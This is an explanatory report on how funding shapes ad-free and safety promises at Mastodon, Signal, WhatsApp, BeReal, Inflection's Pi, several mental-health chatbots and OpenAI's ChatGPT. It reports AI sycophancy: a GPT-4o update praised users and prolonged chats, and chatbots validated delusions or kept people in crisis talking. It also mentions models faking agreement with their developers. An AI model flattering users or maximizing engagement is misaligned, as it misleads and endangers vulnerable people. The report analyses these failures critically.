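An organization without investors can still want to grow, but missing a growth target has different consequences for it. Mastodon wanted to double its active users in 2025, and more users would mean more potential donors. It lost users instead, but still hired more people because Atwood and the other donors did not need to get their money back. Hlatky now says Mastodon aims for slow growth in users and servers. A venture-backed network with a shrinking audience would probably have had to find a buyer, as Ello did.

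Users who paid small amounts still left a large part of the costs to someone else:

| Organization | Costs covered by small payments | Main source of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Cohost, March 2024 | About 40% | Loans from one person |
| Mastodon, 2024 | About 32% | Gifts from one person |
| Signal, 2023–24 | At most about 60% | Other income, and reserves built on one person's loan |

A single backer can be more patient than a venture fund but less dependable. Signal does not have to repay Acton until 2068, whereas Cohost's lender became unreachable as the company was running out of money. A fund's investors have a contract that sets out what they expect, and a company can often find another fund, but Cohost had pledged its only valuable asset to its first lender and had little to offer anyone else.

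Donors can also decide what an organization works on. Atwood gave $100,000 specifically for Mastodon's web interface and $1.5 million for its restructuring. The Sovereign Tech Agency is paying for five agreed pieces of work, including shared blocklists and encrypted private messages. Connected Places, a publication about networks like Mastodon, reports that almost all the money for their infrastructure comes from public bodies, and considers the amounts small. Neither Atwood nor the agency seems to have asked for anything that would keep people scrolling, and blocklists and encryption should make users safer. But work that no donor wants to fund has to compete for the much smaller pool of general donations.

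The other substitute for capital is cheap labor. Hlatky wrote in late 2025 that Mastodon's 14 staff could earn two or three times as much at for-profit competitors. The year before, four moderators cost the organization an average of €150 a month each, though it did not disclose their hours. Hlatky had worked as its finance chief without pay, mostly in the evenings after another job.

Signal shows that a nonprofit doesn't have to underpay people. Its vice president of engineering earned $667,000 in 2022, more than Mastodon spent on its entire team in 2024, and several of its software developers earned over $400,000. Signal could afford this because it had Acton's loan. It may also have had to pay this much, since it needed experts whom large technology companies wanted to hire.

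Most of the unpaid work on Mastodon doesn't appear in the organization's accounts, because it takes place on other people's servers. Owl Owl OÜ's *August 2026 Donation Report* (2026), from a small company that runs several such services, lists 11 donations worth €115 against costs of €688, which include nothing for anyone's time. The company paid the difference itself. Hof (2026), in *Fediverse Report*, describes running a server as largely volunteer work that can suddenly become urgent. In October 2026, volunteers rushed to protect their servers from a security flaw, and the operators of one in Bonn had to take their services offline for a time.

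## What happens to the promise when the company is bought?

After a company is sold, the buyer decides whether to keep a promise it did not make. Brian Acton could lend Signal so much money because he and Jan Koum had sold WhatsApp, a messaging app they had promised to keep free of ads, to Facebook, which depended on ad revenue. Facebook, now called Meta, kept ads out of WhatsApp for eleven years. BeReal, a photo-sharing app, began showing ads to Americans ten months after its sale. Inflection AI, which makes the chatbot Pi, was not sold, but Microsoft hired nearly all its staff in 2024 and licensed its technology.

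### WhatsApp stayed free of ads for eleven years

Koum and Acton had spent a combined 20 years at Yahoo, partly on selling ads, before they started WhatsApp in 2009. Koum published their case against advertising on June 18, 2012, according to *Online Ads and Data Privacy* (2025) by Threema, a rival messaging app. He objected largely to how advertising uses engineers' time. At a company that sells ads, he wrote, many engineers work on collecting and sorting personal data, and the result is a slightly different banner. WhatsApp charged its users instead, and when people asked why they had to pay, the founders replied, "Have you considered the alternative?" The price was 99 cents, charged once on iPhones and every year after the first on other phones.

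The promise covered ads and data but not how much people used the app. In the same post, which Firstpost quotes, Koum wrote that he wanted WhatsApp to be "the product that keeps you awake". He meant that people would stay up talking to their friends. Still, a company could have kept every promise in the post while pushing its staff to increase daily users.

Scientific American's *Do Words Match Deeds for WhatsApp CEO?* recalls that early in 2014 Koum was still talking about a company that would last "10, 20, 50 years". That February, Facebook announced that it would buy WhatsApp for $19 billion. Even if a billion people had paid a dollar every year, WhatsApp would have needed 19 years to collect that much, so the fees alone could not justify the price. According to TechCentral, the sale gave Koum a fortune of $6.8 billion and eight of the roughly 50 employees more than $100 million each.

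The privacy group EPIC asked the US Federal Trade Commission to block Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp, arguing that Facebook absorbs user data from the companies it buys. WhatsApp co-founder Jan Koum answered in a public post, which EPIC (2014) quotes, that private communication was "very personal" to him and that the partnership would not compromise the founders' vision. He may well have meant it, but Facebook would have the final say once WhatsApp became its subsidiary.

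WhatsApp dropped its fee in January 2016. According to Fortune (2016), it had nearly a billion users by then, many without a bank card, and said that collecting a dollar from each was getting too difficult. Facebook could easily do without the money, but the fee had allowed WhatsApp to refuse ads without relying on a rich owner. By Koum's own reasoning, users who no longer paid had reason to think about the alternative, which was advertising.

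The promise about data failed first. In August 2016 WhatsApp began sharing some account information with Facebook, and The Independent contrasted the change with a line from the 2012 post: "Your data isn't even in the picture." Acton left in 2017, and Koum followed in 2018 amid disputes over privacy and data.

WhatsApp's ban on ads lasted another seven years without either founder there to defend it. It probably survived mainly because Meta earned enough from ads on Facebook and Instagram to treat WhatsApp as an expense. The risk that ads would drive people to another messaging app may have helped too.

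In June 2025 Meta announced ads for WhatsApp's Updates tab, which it said 1.5 billion people used every day. Fortune (2025) reported that the ads would appear among users' disappearing photos and videos there, and that businesses could pay to promote their channels. Meta did not put ads in private conversations. Siegler, a technology commentator, expects the ads to spread, and noticed that the 2012 post was still on WhatsApp's blog.

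### BeReal's new owner wanted ads at once

BeReal made its promise mostly through its design. Alexis Barreyat, a former GoPro employee, created the app in reaction to the polish of other social networks. Once a day, at an unpredictable time, the app gave users two minutes to photograph whatever they were doing. In 2022 they could post only once a day and could not edit the picture, Glossy reported. There were no likes or follower counts, and the company warned in its App Store description, "BeReal won't make you famous." Photos disappeared after 24 hours.

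These rules limited how long anyone could spend on the app, because users soon ran out of friends' photos to look at. But the company did not refuse engagement. It used a daily notification to bring people back, and the announcement of the sale advertised that half of the app's users opened it at least six days a week (BeReal, 2024).

BeReal raised $30 million from Andreessen Horowitz and other investors, according to Bienasz, and topped Apple's chart of social apps in 2022. It is unclear how many users it then lost. PrimeTel's *BeReal is acquired by Voodoo for €500 million* (2024) cites an analysis by the newsletter Platformer that found monthly users dropped from 15 million to 6 million between October 2022 and March 2023. But the app had 25 million daily users when it was sold, so the earlier figures may have counted something narrower. Business Insider's *BeReal is being acquired and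 its CEO is stepping down* (2024) reported that the company was struggling to grow and had less than a year of money left.

BeReal was losing about $3 million a month, according to Sacra's *Voodoo Monetizes BeReal for Gen Z*, a short research note for investors. That was 7.5 cents for each of its 40 million monthly users. In theory, BeReal could have covered the loss if 4 percent of its users had paid $2 a month. But most users were young, and it is hard to charge for something people use for a few minutes a day.

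Voodoo, a French publisher of mobile games, bought BeReal in June 2024 for €500 million. It paid about a third up front, and the rest included payments tied to later results, according to a Sifted report cited in PocketGamer.biz's *Voodoo snaps up photo-sharing app BeReal in €500m deal* (2024). Sellers paid this way stand to gain if the new owner makes the business grow, so they have little reason to insist on restraint.

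Barreyat stayed only for a transition, and the head of Wizz, another of Voodoo's social apps, took over. Voodoo's chief executive, Alexandre Yazdi, told Business Insider that he wanted 100 million daily users within two years. He planned to add video, a chat feature and more ways to post. He did not consider subscriptions a proven model for social networks, and called introducing ads as soon as possible "a no-brainer".

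Ads in the US followed in April 2025. Advertisers can take over a user's whole feed, promote individual posts or pay for each click. Sacra reports that BeReal has run more than 200 campaigns and now breaks even. But it puts the app's monthly users at a little over 40 million, about the same as at the sale, so daily users must be well below 100 million. Voodoo seems to have repaired BeReal's finances by selling ads rather than by adding users.

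### Microsoft hired Inflection's staff without buying the company

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, started Inflection in 2022 with the researcher Karén Simonyan and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. They made it a public benefit corporation, and *An Inflection point* (Suleyman, Hoffman and Simonyan, 2023) gives the need for a "safety-first approach" to AI as the reason.

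Inflection released Pi in May 2023 as a supportive companion for conversation. *DeepMind cofounder's new A.I. chatbot is a good listener* (Kahn, 2023) reports that Suleyman stressed how little Pi could do. It did not write code or school essays, and he hoped these limits made it safer. Inflection trained Pi to keep its answers short, partly to reduce the chance of it straying into something disturbing, and to suggest professional help to people who seemed in danger.

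Inflection promised less about engagement than its talk of safety might suggest. Suleyman told Kahn that people should eventually pay for Pi, so that the company would not make money by selling their data or attention. This was a plan for a subscription, but Pi was free at the time. Inflection did not promise in either the interview or the launch statement to avoid counting users or the time they spent. Pi's manner was also well suited to keeping people talking. In the demonstration Kahn saw, it validated what he told it and asked him questions.

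VentureBeat reported in 2024 that Inflection had raised $1.525 billion and that its chatbot, Pi, had about 6 million monthly users and over a million daily users. On those figures, the average user opened Pi on about five days a month. If 5 percent of monthly users had paid $20 a month, Inflection would have taken in $72 million a year and needed about 21 years to match what investors had put in. In *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), Britain's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, found that Pi, unlike many of its rivals, had not managed to increase its user numbers much or retain its users.

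In March 2024 Inflection and Microsoft made a hire-and-license deal, in which a large company takes on a startup's staff and licenses its technology without buying the company. It had five parts:

1. Microsoft offered jobs to Inflection's employees, and about 70 moved, which was almost the whole team. Suleyman became chief executive of a new division called Microsoft AI, and Simonyan became its chief scientist.
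2. Microsoft paid for a license to Inflection's technology, so that the new hires could use what they knew without the risk of a lawsuit. *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection* puts this at $620 million of the roughly $650 million that Microsoft reportedly paid in all.
3. Inflection and its shareholders accepted a further payment to give up any legal claims over the hiring.
4. Microsoft increased a line of credit that it already provided to Inflection and loosened the limits on how Inflection could spend it.
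5. Microsoft assigned some of the people it had hired to help Inflection's new staff for a transition period.

Inflection kept Pi and its models, and it could sell the same technology to others because the license was not exclusive. Hoffman, who sat on both companies' boards, said that all of Inflection's investors would have a "good outcome". Solis (2024) puts their return at 1.5 times what they invested. If every investor got that return, Microsoft's $650 million payment could not have covered it alone, because Inflection had raised more than twice that amount.

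Microsoft told Britain's Competition and Markets Authority that an outright purchase was "not an option" because it already had an assistant, Copilot, and did not want Pi's users, a second chatbot or another trademark. Kylie Robison of Fortune gave a different reason, that competition authorities would have challenged an acquisition. The regulator ruled that the deal was a merger even though Microsoft had not bought the company, because the team and its knowledge were the core of the business. It allowed the deal, since Pi was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much.

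Other companies made similar arrangements that summer. According to Axios' *Inflection caps its Pi chatbot amid enterprise pivot* (2024), Amazon hired leaders of the startup Adept and licensed its technology, and Google did the same with Character.AI, hiring its founders and about two dozen researchers.

### Why a clause that binds buyers misses such a deal

Even if Inflection's charter had contained a clause binding any buyer, like Ello's, Microsoft would not have triggered it, because it did not buy the company. The clause would still have bound Inflection, which now had about a dozen employees, but the people who had built Pi could have used a licensed copy of the same technology in an ad-funded product. Inflection's status as a public benefit corporation likewise imposed duties on its own directors but not on Microsoft's.

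The British regulator found that it had jurisdiction over Microsoft's deal because it looked at which activities had moved, regardless of what the contracts called the transaction. A charter could take the same approach by treating a license as a sale if the licensee also hires most of the staff, or it could require every license to bind the licensee to the promise.

No charter can stop employees from resigning, however. Inflection's leverage came from the license and the waiver of legal claims, both of which required its consent. Microsoft was willing to pay hundreds of millions of dollars for them, so a board determined to protect the promise could have asked for conditions. But it would have been bargaining from a weak position, because the company's founders were leaving and its product earned nothing.

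### Pi survived as a sideline

Inflection AI said in *The new Inflection* (2024) that it would concentrate on business customers and make no immediate changes to Pi. Robison described the chatbot as "soon-to-be-extinct". According to Neowin's *Inflection pivots from personal chatbot after Microsoft nabs founders*, Inflection announced in May that it was withdrawing Pi from Facebook Messenger and WhatsApp. In August it limited how much the heaviest users could send for free. Sean White, who had replaced Suleyman as chief executive, told Axios that some people sent many messages a minute "for hours at a time". Until shortly before then, the company had been considering phasing out the consumer version.

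Inflection introduced the limit to save on computing, but the limit may also have worked much like the breaks that OpenAI's safety researchers had proposed. Inflection let users export their conversations, which gave them more protection against a closure than Ello's members had.

A year after the deal, in Tech Brew's *Inflection's CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year*, White insisted that "there was no acquisition". He said Inflection kept Pi free partly to fulfil its public benefit purpose and partly because Pi was a good example of what the company's models could do. Hundreds of customers were paying to use those models in their own products. Pi therefore doesn't have to make money itself, but it depends on the success of Inflection's business selling models to other companies.

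Pi was still running in July 2026, when Inflection AI (2026) announced improvements to its voice and memory and new tools for reminders, to-do lists and shopping. The company also launched Pi Journeys, a version for people going through changes such as becoming a parent or caregiver. Inflection remained a public benefit corporation. The announcement doesn't mention ads or give the number of users. The company appears to have kept to Suleyman's aim of not selling attention, though its paying customers have turned out to be businesses rather than the users he had in mind.

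### Can a rich owner shelter a promise?

WhatsApp is the best argument for selling. Under Facebook, it ran without ads for longer than Ello existed, while serving far more people than have ever used Signal or Mastodon. TechCentral calls WhatsApp a "prominent cash sink". A venture fund could hardly have waited so long for revenue, and donors have not fully covered even Signal's costs.

WhatsApp may not have needed a larger company's protection. If one in ten of its billion users had kept paying a dollar a year, it would have had $100 million in annual revenue. It had only about 50 employees when Facebook bought it. At $500,000 each for pay and overheads, they would have cost $25 million a year, leaving $75 million for servers and everything else. That might have been enough for WhatsApp to stay independent, although it would have grown more slowly if it had turned away people who could not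 pay.

The case for a sale is stronger with BeReal, which had no comparable income and was running out of money. Without a buyer, it would have had to sell ads itself, persuade its users to pay, or close. Its users lost an ad-free app that probably could not have lasted much longer in that form. But a buyer does not always save the product: Snowflake bought Neeva to serve Snowflake's own business, and Neeva's search engine still closed.

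An owner's wealth doesn't determine how long it will keep a promise not to run ads. Meta was much richer in 2025 than Facebook had been in 2014, so it could still have afforded an ad-free WhatsApp. But WhatsApp's growth had made the promise more expensive to keep, as well as more valuable to the public. With 1.5 billion people opening the Updates tab every day, earning an average of one dollar a year from each would bring Meta $1.5 billion a year.

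## What happens when a mental-health chatbot puts safety before use?

Inflection limited Pi's heaviest users to save on computing. A chatbot that offers emotional support may have to turn its heaviest users away because they may be the people it is most likely to harm. Suppose 950 of an app's 1,000 weekly users send 10 messages each, and the other 50, who are in serious trouble, send 200 each. If the app persuades those 50 to see a human therapist instead, it loses 5 percent of its users but just over half of its messages.

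*AI Mental Health Apps*, a 2026 assessment by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates products for children, describes a conflict between care, which succeeds when people recover and need less of it, and subscription apps, which need people to return. Obsessive-compulsive disorder is the clearest case. People with the disorder feel driven to seek reassurance, and the standard treatment works by withholding it until the anxiety passes. A chatbot that gives reassurance at any hour does the opposite, so using it more could make the illness worse. This is an inference from how the treatment works, not a result from a trial of chatbots.

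### Yara AI closed before it could charge anyone

Joe Braidwood, a technology executive, launched Yara AI in 2024 with Richard Stott, a clinical psychologist. Their app offered free emotional support, and they planned to add a subscription. Lazzaro reported in *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down* (2025) that the company had less than $1 million in funding and users in the "low thousands". The company tried to keep users from forming a relationship with the chatbot, and it avoided OpenAI's models because Braidwood worried about sycophancy.

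Yara eventually gave the chatbot two modes. One offered support, and the other tried to move the person out of the app and toward help as quickly as possible, so it succeeded when the user left. It was hard to know when to switch. Braidwood said that language models are poor at noticing small signs that build up over time, and Common Sense Media's testers found the same weakness in other apps. One tester showed signs of an eating disorder, but Wysa, a chatbot with more than 6 million users, started its crisis procedure only when the tester named a laxative.

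In November 2025 the founders closed the app and cancelled the subscription. Braidwood wrote that AI could help with everyday stress but became dangerous when someone in crisis turned to it. He told Lazzaro that nothing alarming had happened on Yara. He pointed instead to the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents blamed ChatGPT, and to Anthropic's finding that models sometimes fake agreement with their developers' aims. OpenAI's disclosure that more than a million people a week expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT finally prompted the decision.

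His other reasons were legal and commercial. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, and five other states had laws on AI therapy or mental-health chatbots by October 2026 (Moen, 2026, *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*). Braidwood said the Illinois law made it harder to raise money, because Yara would have to convince investors that it wasn't heading for legal liability. A venture capital fund was interested, but he felt he could not pitch to it in good conscience.

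Yara had run out of money in July, before the Illinois law and OpenAI's disclosure, so neither can explain the shortage, though both help explain why the founders didn't try harder to end it. Investors were still funding the market. That same month, a rival called Slingshot raised $93 million, as Behavioral Health Business reported in *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns*. Safety concerns may well have stopped Braidwood from looking for more money. But this is his own account, and he has since started a company that works on AI safety. An app with so few users and no cash might also have closed anyway.

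Yara's clean record is also limited evidence that its safeguards work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has offered a hypothetical in which 0.1 percent of users are mentally fragile. At that rate, 3,000 users would include three such people. A therapy app surely attracts a higher proportion, but a company of Yara's size could still run for a year without learning how its safeguards would perform in an emergency.

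### A tarot reader that charged its heaviest users

According to Platformer's *These founders realized their bot was unsafe* (2025), Luke Whiting and Max Ockner used Claude to run a set of characters on Instagram, including a math tutor and a life coach. They had not set out to offer therapy. Anyone could chat for free at first, but after a certain number of messages the bot sent a link to pay a few dollars to continue. Most of the characters attracted little interest, but a tarot reader called Iris Winter did better.

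As thousands of messages came in, the two founders, Whiting and Ockner, saw that a significant number of users were suffering. Some were close to homelessness, and others wrote about harming themselves. A small group chatted with the bot incessantly. The founders decided to shut the bot down.

The founders' way of charging put safety and revenue in unusually direct conflict. Iris Winter asked for money only after a long conversation, so the people who could not stop talking were also the most likely to pay. Telling one of them to take a break could have lost the founders a sale. But the business they gave up was very small, and a company with staff to pay might have found the same decision much harder.

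### Woebot could not afford approval

Alison Darcy, a clinical psychologist, founded Woebot Health in 2017. Its chatbot, Woebot, led people through exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful patterns of thought. According to Harvard's *Woebot*, the chatbot sent only messages that the company had approved in advance. It could therefore misunderstand someone, but it could not make up a reply praising a delusion.

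Woebot was restrained in its scripts and testing, but it did not discourage regular use. In its App Store listing, Woebot Labs promised that the chatbot would check in with users every day. The company also listed 18 trials and more than 1.5 million people who had talked to Woebot, and promised never to sell or share personal data with advertisers.

Woebot Health raised $123 million, Refractor's *Therapy shock* reported, or about $82 for every person who had ever talked to Woebot. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave Woebot's program for postpartum depression a "breakthrough" designation. The designation can speed up a review, but the company still needed marketing authorization to sell the program as a treatment. It retired the app on June 30, 2025. In an interview that Aguilar (2025) summarized in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, Darcy blamed the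 shutdown on the cost and difficulty of obtaining that authorization.

Woebot Health had trouble with authorization even before it tried to add a language model. It ran its own trial of a generative version, and Campellone et al. (2025) took the results as initial evidence that generative AI could work in such a product with the right guardrails. But the FDA had at the time given developers no guidance on how to test products built on language models, so the company had no clear way to get one approved.

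More than a year later, little had changed. In September 2026, the FDA's list of authorized AI devices had 1,614 entries, but none was a generative product for a mental-health condition (Moen, 2026, *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*). An advisory committee discussed the subject in November 2025, and the agency has published no guidance since. The FDA has cleared a diabetes app that talks to patients through a language model. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* explains that the model handles only the conversation, while a fixed algorithm handles the insulin dosing. A therapy chatbot would have trouble separating treatment from conversation in this way, because the conversation is the treatment.

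General assistants avoid the cost of approval because their makers don't sell them as treatments. Rousmaniere, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT may be the largest provider of mental health support*, suggest that chatbots such as ChatGPT already give more Americans mental-health support than any hospital network or therapy app. Lazzaro reports that many of Yara's potential users relied on general chatbots. In Aguilar's summary, Darcy did not name competition as the cause, but free rivals must have made it harder to justify spending more on approval.

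Woebot Health itself stayed in business. Darcy told Aguilar that nine people were working on a new product that would avoid the FDA. The rules had thus removed a scripted, heavily tested chatbot from the market while people kept discussing the same problems with untested ones. Woebot's users had about two months' warning. HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) reported that the company let them download their conversations and promised to anonymize their account data. Two other apps, Earkick and Youper, disappeared from app stores in April 2026 while Common Sense Media was testing them. They had reported more than 3 million users in total, none of whom received notice or a referral to other care.

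### Do careful products fail more often?

The 2026 catalogue *Mental health startup graveyard* covers 542 digital mental-health companies that closed, went bankrupt, changed direction or were absorbed by others. It reports that 53 percent of products meant to replace a therapist failed, compared with 27 percent of those that kept a clinician involved. Its compiler, Pavel Trubetskov, sells a competing product, a voice-based therapy diary introduced in *Voice CBT diary with offline AI*.

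The catalogue leaves out companies that are still running, so these percentages are not failure rates. Suppose that out of 100 chatbots, five have closed, five have found buyers and 90 are still running, while out of 100 services staffed by clinicians, 18 have closed, 42 have found buyers and 40 are still running. Closures would make up half of the chatbots' exits and only 30 percent of the services' exits, even though the services were more than three times as likely to close.

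Readers on the forum Hacker News also suspected that AI had produced the 391-page report. The author replied that the work had begun with manual inspection and that all the data had been checked, but in the same discussion wrongly called Woebot's shutdown a bankruptcy. The catalogue may be useful as a list of names, but its percentages cannot show which kind of product lasts.

A study of 865 mental-health apps, summarized by Omnicuris (2026), a site for doctors, is more informative because it followed both apps that survived and apps that did not. In a little under six years, 464 of them disappeared from app stores. The median life was 1,952 days for general wellness apps and 172 days for the few schizophrenia apps. This fits the idea that products for the sickest people are the hardest to sustain, but small developers may be part of the explanation. Apps that ran only on Android had more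 than twice the risk of removal of apps that ran on both Android and iOS.

Clinical evidence does not seem to keep an app available either. Only 52 percent of apps tested in rigorous trials were available to the public, and the more effective ones were no more likely to be available, according to Orygen's *New research reveals disconnect* (2026). The underlying review, *Public availability of evidence-based mental health apps*, found that eight of 14 apps for depression and 10 of 13 for anxiety could still be downloaded. Some of the unavailable apps were presumably research projects never meant for sale.

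### Schools pay for a human to step in

Braidwood still thinks AI can support people's mental health, but would rather a health system or a nonprofit ran it than a consumer company. Two products that American schools provide to students, Alongside and Sonar, come closer to that arrangement. In early 2026, Common Sense Media tested both, along with three consumer apps, with testers posing as children and teenagers. Psychiatrists at Stanford reviewed the exchanges, which numbered more than 3,100.

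| | Sonar | Alongside | Wysa's consumer app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who replies | A human coach, with suggestions from AI | A chatbot | A chatbot |
| Reach | Over 25,000 young people | Over 100,000 students | Over 6 million users |
| In a simulated crisis | Staff called the guardian and told the school | School staff received an alert, and a person contacted the guardian | Testers could leave the crisis procedure by choosing "You misunderstood" |
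| Risk rating | Minimal | Low | Unacceptable |

With both school products, someone phoned the test account's guardian within 15 minutes of the first disclosure. Alongside also turns off its chat if a student sends more than 60 messages in three hours. Wysa, by contrast, tended to end its replies with questions that kept the conversation going. Common Sense Media attributes the gap mainly to these design choices, not to better AI. But Alongside's software made a serious mistake when it marked a disclosure of suicidal thoughts as carrying no risk, because a counselor might then have overlooked it.

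The tests involved a handful of staged emergencies, so they don't establish how quickly either company would respond on a night when many students needed help. The institute that ran them gets some of its money from makers of the technologies it evaluates, according to Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026), though the institute says it has full editorial independence. A quick phone call also doesn't establish that the product helps students get better. In the largest study of Alongside, distress across all students had fallen after one month but the improvement was gone by the third, though those who began with high distress were still doing better. The results for depression, anxiety and loneliness were mostly null.

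### Does an institution pay for recovery or for use?

When a school pays a flat fee, the vendor has no reason to prolong conversations. At Sonar, each extra message also takes up a coach's time. But usage can matter again when the contract comes up for renewal. Suppose a school pays $20,000 a year to cover 2,000 students. If 100 of them use the service, it costs $200 per user; if 1,000 do, it costs $20. The lower figure is easier for an administrator to defend in a budget, which gives the vendor a reason to want more students using the service.

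Still, a count of students is a less harmful target than a count of messages. A student who has two conversations and then sees a counselor counts the same as one who chats every night. A vendor can raise the count by reaching more students briefly, and sending the most troubled ones to someone better qualified doesn't lower it.

Paying for outcomes would go further, but the buyer would have to choose which outcome. On the results above, a school would have owed Alongside nothing if it paid for lower distress among all students after three months, but would have owed something if it counted only the most distressed students. PHTI's *Virtual Solutions Depression Anxiety Assessment Report* (2025) can help some buyers with such judgments, since it reviews the clinical and economic effects of digital products using published research and company data. Common Sense Media advises schools to ask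 how fast a vendor responds to a crisis and whether it has tested its procedures, which are easier to check.

Investors appear to want both outcomes and use. *AI in Mental Health 2026*, by the consultancy research2guidance, reports that they now pass over "low-engagement companion bots" that have no link to an insurer, employer or health provider and no measurable effect on health. But a company can raise engagement without tricks. *Mental Health Apps Gain High Uptake but Struggle With Adherence, Retention* (HCPLive, 2025) describes an analysis of 79 trials in which reminders and human support kept people using mental-health apps, while game-like rewards did not. The human support that makes Sonar safer may therefore also help it keep users, though it costs far more than game-like rewards.

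Britain's National Health Service (NHS) has bought digital products for longer than most institutions. Hitcham (2026), in *Adoption of Digital Mental Health Interventions*, asked NHS mental-health providers in England, Scotland and Wales which products they paid for to treat common conditions in adults. They named 19, compared with 48 in a 2015 survey of England. The real drop is probably smaller, because the earlier survey also counted products that the NHS only recommended. Only two of the original 48 were still in use: SilverCloud, a self-help course, and IESO, which connects patients with a human therapist by text. Among the 47 English trusts that gave usable answers, four paid for Wysa and six for Limbic, an AI assistant that helps to assess new patients.

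An institution can thus support a product for a decade, but institutions tend to choose only a few products, and even those may become unavailable despite a contract. Before it shut down, Woebot had turned to institutions, and people needed an access code from an employer, a health provider or another partner to use the app. In Britain, the charity Racing Welfare (2023) had offered Woebot to the people it supports since 2020. On April 5, 2023, it told them that the company was withdrawing from the country and that the app would stop working for them on April 24. The charity could offer its own telephone counselors instead, but someone who had found the app alone would not have had that option.

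## Did OpenAI's promise not to chase attention survive competition?

Unlike Yara's founders, who could close their chatbot when they stopped trusting it, OpenAI could not realistically close ChatGPT, which had 800 million weekly users by October 2025 and supported a company valuation of $500 billion. It tried to make the product safer while keeping it growing. In August 2025 it promised not to measure success by how much time people spent using the product, and no evidence has emerged that it broke that promise. But it never promised to stop tracking how many people came back, and in October it set a company goal of increasing daily users.

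### OpenAI starts counting its users

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, and its staff were used to judging releases by whether the technology impressed people. Nick Turley, who had worked at Dropbox and Instacart, joined in the summer of 2022 to develop products that could make money, and helped launch ChatGPT a few months later. In early 2023 the company hired an audience-measurement firm, which it has since bought, to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was "controversial at the time" because some colleagues did not see why usage mattered.

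OpenAI gradually came to treat its user counts as a measure of success, though companies also need them for routine decisions such as how much computing power to rent. By April 2025, daily and weekly return rates were an important measure for Turley's team. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* also mentions a leaked strategy paper from that January, which presented ChatGPT as a "super assistant" that would compete with human interaction.

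### How an A/B test overrode a warning

OpenAI's own account and the employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries together show how the company came to release the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025:

1. Engineers made many versions of the model and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the tests before launch measured sycophancy.
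2. OpenAI gave the finalists to small groups of users in an A/B test. One version, which staff called HH, stood out. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day.
3. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH by hand, in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". The team thought it felt off, because it was too eager to prolong conversations and to praise the user.
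4. The company had to decide whether to hold back a model with good test results because of a few people's impressions. It released HH on April 25.
5. Users complained at once. When one of them jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring GG, the version from late March.

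The Model Behavior team was at a disadvantage because the product team could measure return visits, while OpenAI had no measure of flattery. It could have had one, since its rival Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. The A/B result and the team's complaint may even have reflected the same behavior, because a chatbot that is eager to keep people talking is likely to bring some of them back.

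The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. OpenAI also wrote that it looks at "usage patterns" in A/B tests, but it did not mention that HH had increased return visits, which the public learned from employees.

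OpenAI said the release was "the wrong call" and promised to block future launches over a model's behavior even when A/B results looked good. But its April remedy was only partial, because GG flattered people too. Chief executive Sam Altman admitted that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because an earlier version would have been worse at math, science and coding, so a flattering model remained the default until August.

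Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. HH cannot explain most of these cases because it lasted only a few days. Adam Raine, for example, had been discussing suicide with ChatGPT since March. A list of cases also doesn't show how many of these people would have fallen ill anyway.

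### What OpenAI promised in August 2025

On August 4, 2025, OpenAI wrote that instead of measuring success by "time spent or clicks", it cared more about whether people left having done what they came for. It added, "Often, less time in the product is a sign it worked." The same day, it introduced break reminders that its safety researchers had proposed months earlier. During long sessions, it asked people whether this was a good time to stop and showed them two buttons, one labeled "Keep chatting".

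OpenAI qualified the promise in the next sentence, saying it would also watch how regularly people came back, which it took as a sign that they found ChatGPT useful. Further on, it said that people whom ChatGPT genuinely helped would decide to subscribe "for the long haul". The company thus never claimed to be indifferent to loyalty, which its subscription revenue depended on.

OpenAI also made GPT-5 its default model that month. GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking. In October, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental-health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. Researchers at MIT also found improvement, except in how the model responded to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

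Some users complained that the safer model, GPT-5, was cold and that they had lost a friend, much as one would expect from the experiments on sycophancy. Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers.

### Did the "Code Orange" memo break the promise?

In October 2025, the month OpenAI adopted a new for-profit structure, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four people with access to the company's Slack described the message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Turley wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

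If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users opened it on 3.5 days a week on average, 400 million people would use it on a typical day. OpenAI could raise that to 420 million by attracting 40 million more weekly users with the same habits, or by getting each existing user to come on one extra day about every six weeks. Sessions wouldn't have to get longer, but total time spent would still rise by 5 percent unless they got shorter.

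Read literally, the memo does not break the August promise. OpenAI had said it would not measure success by time spent or clicks, and the number of daily users is a different measure. It had also said it would track whether people came back each day. A team could pursue a modest goal for daily users by improving the product, such as by making answers faster or more accurate. The memo's other goals are not public, and some may have limited how employees could pursue this one.

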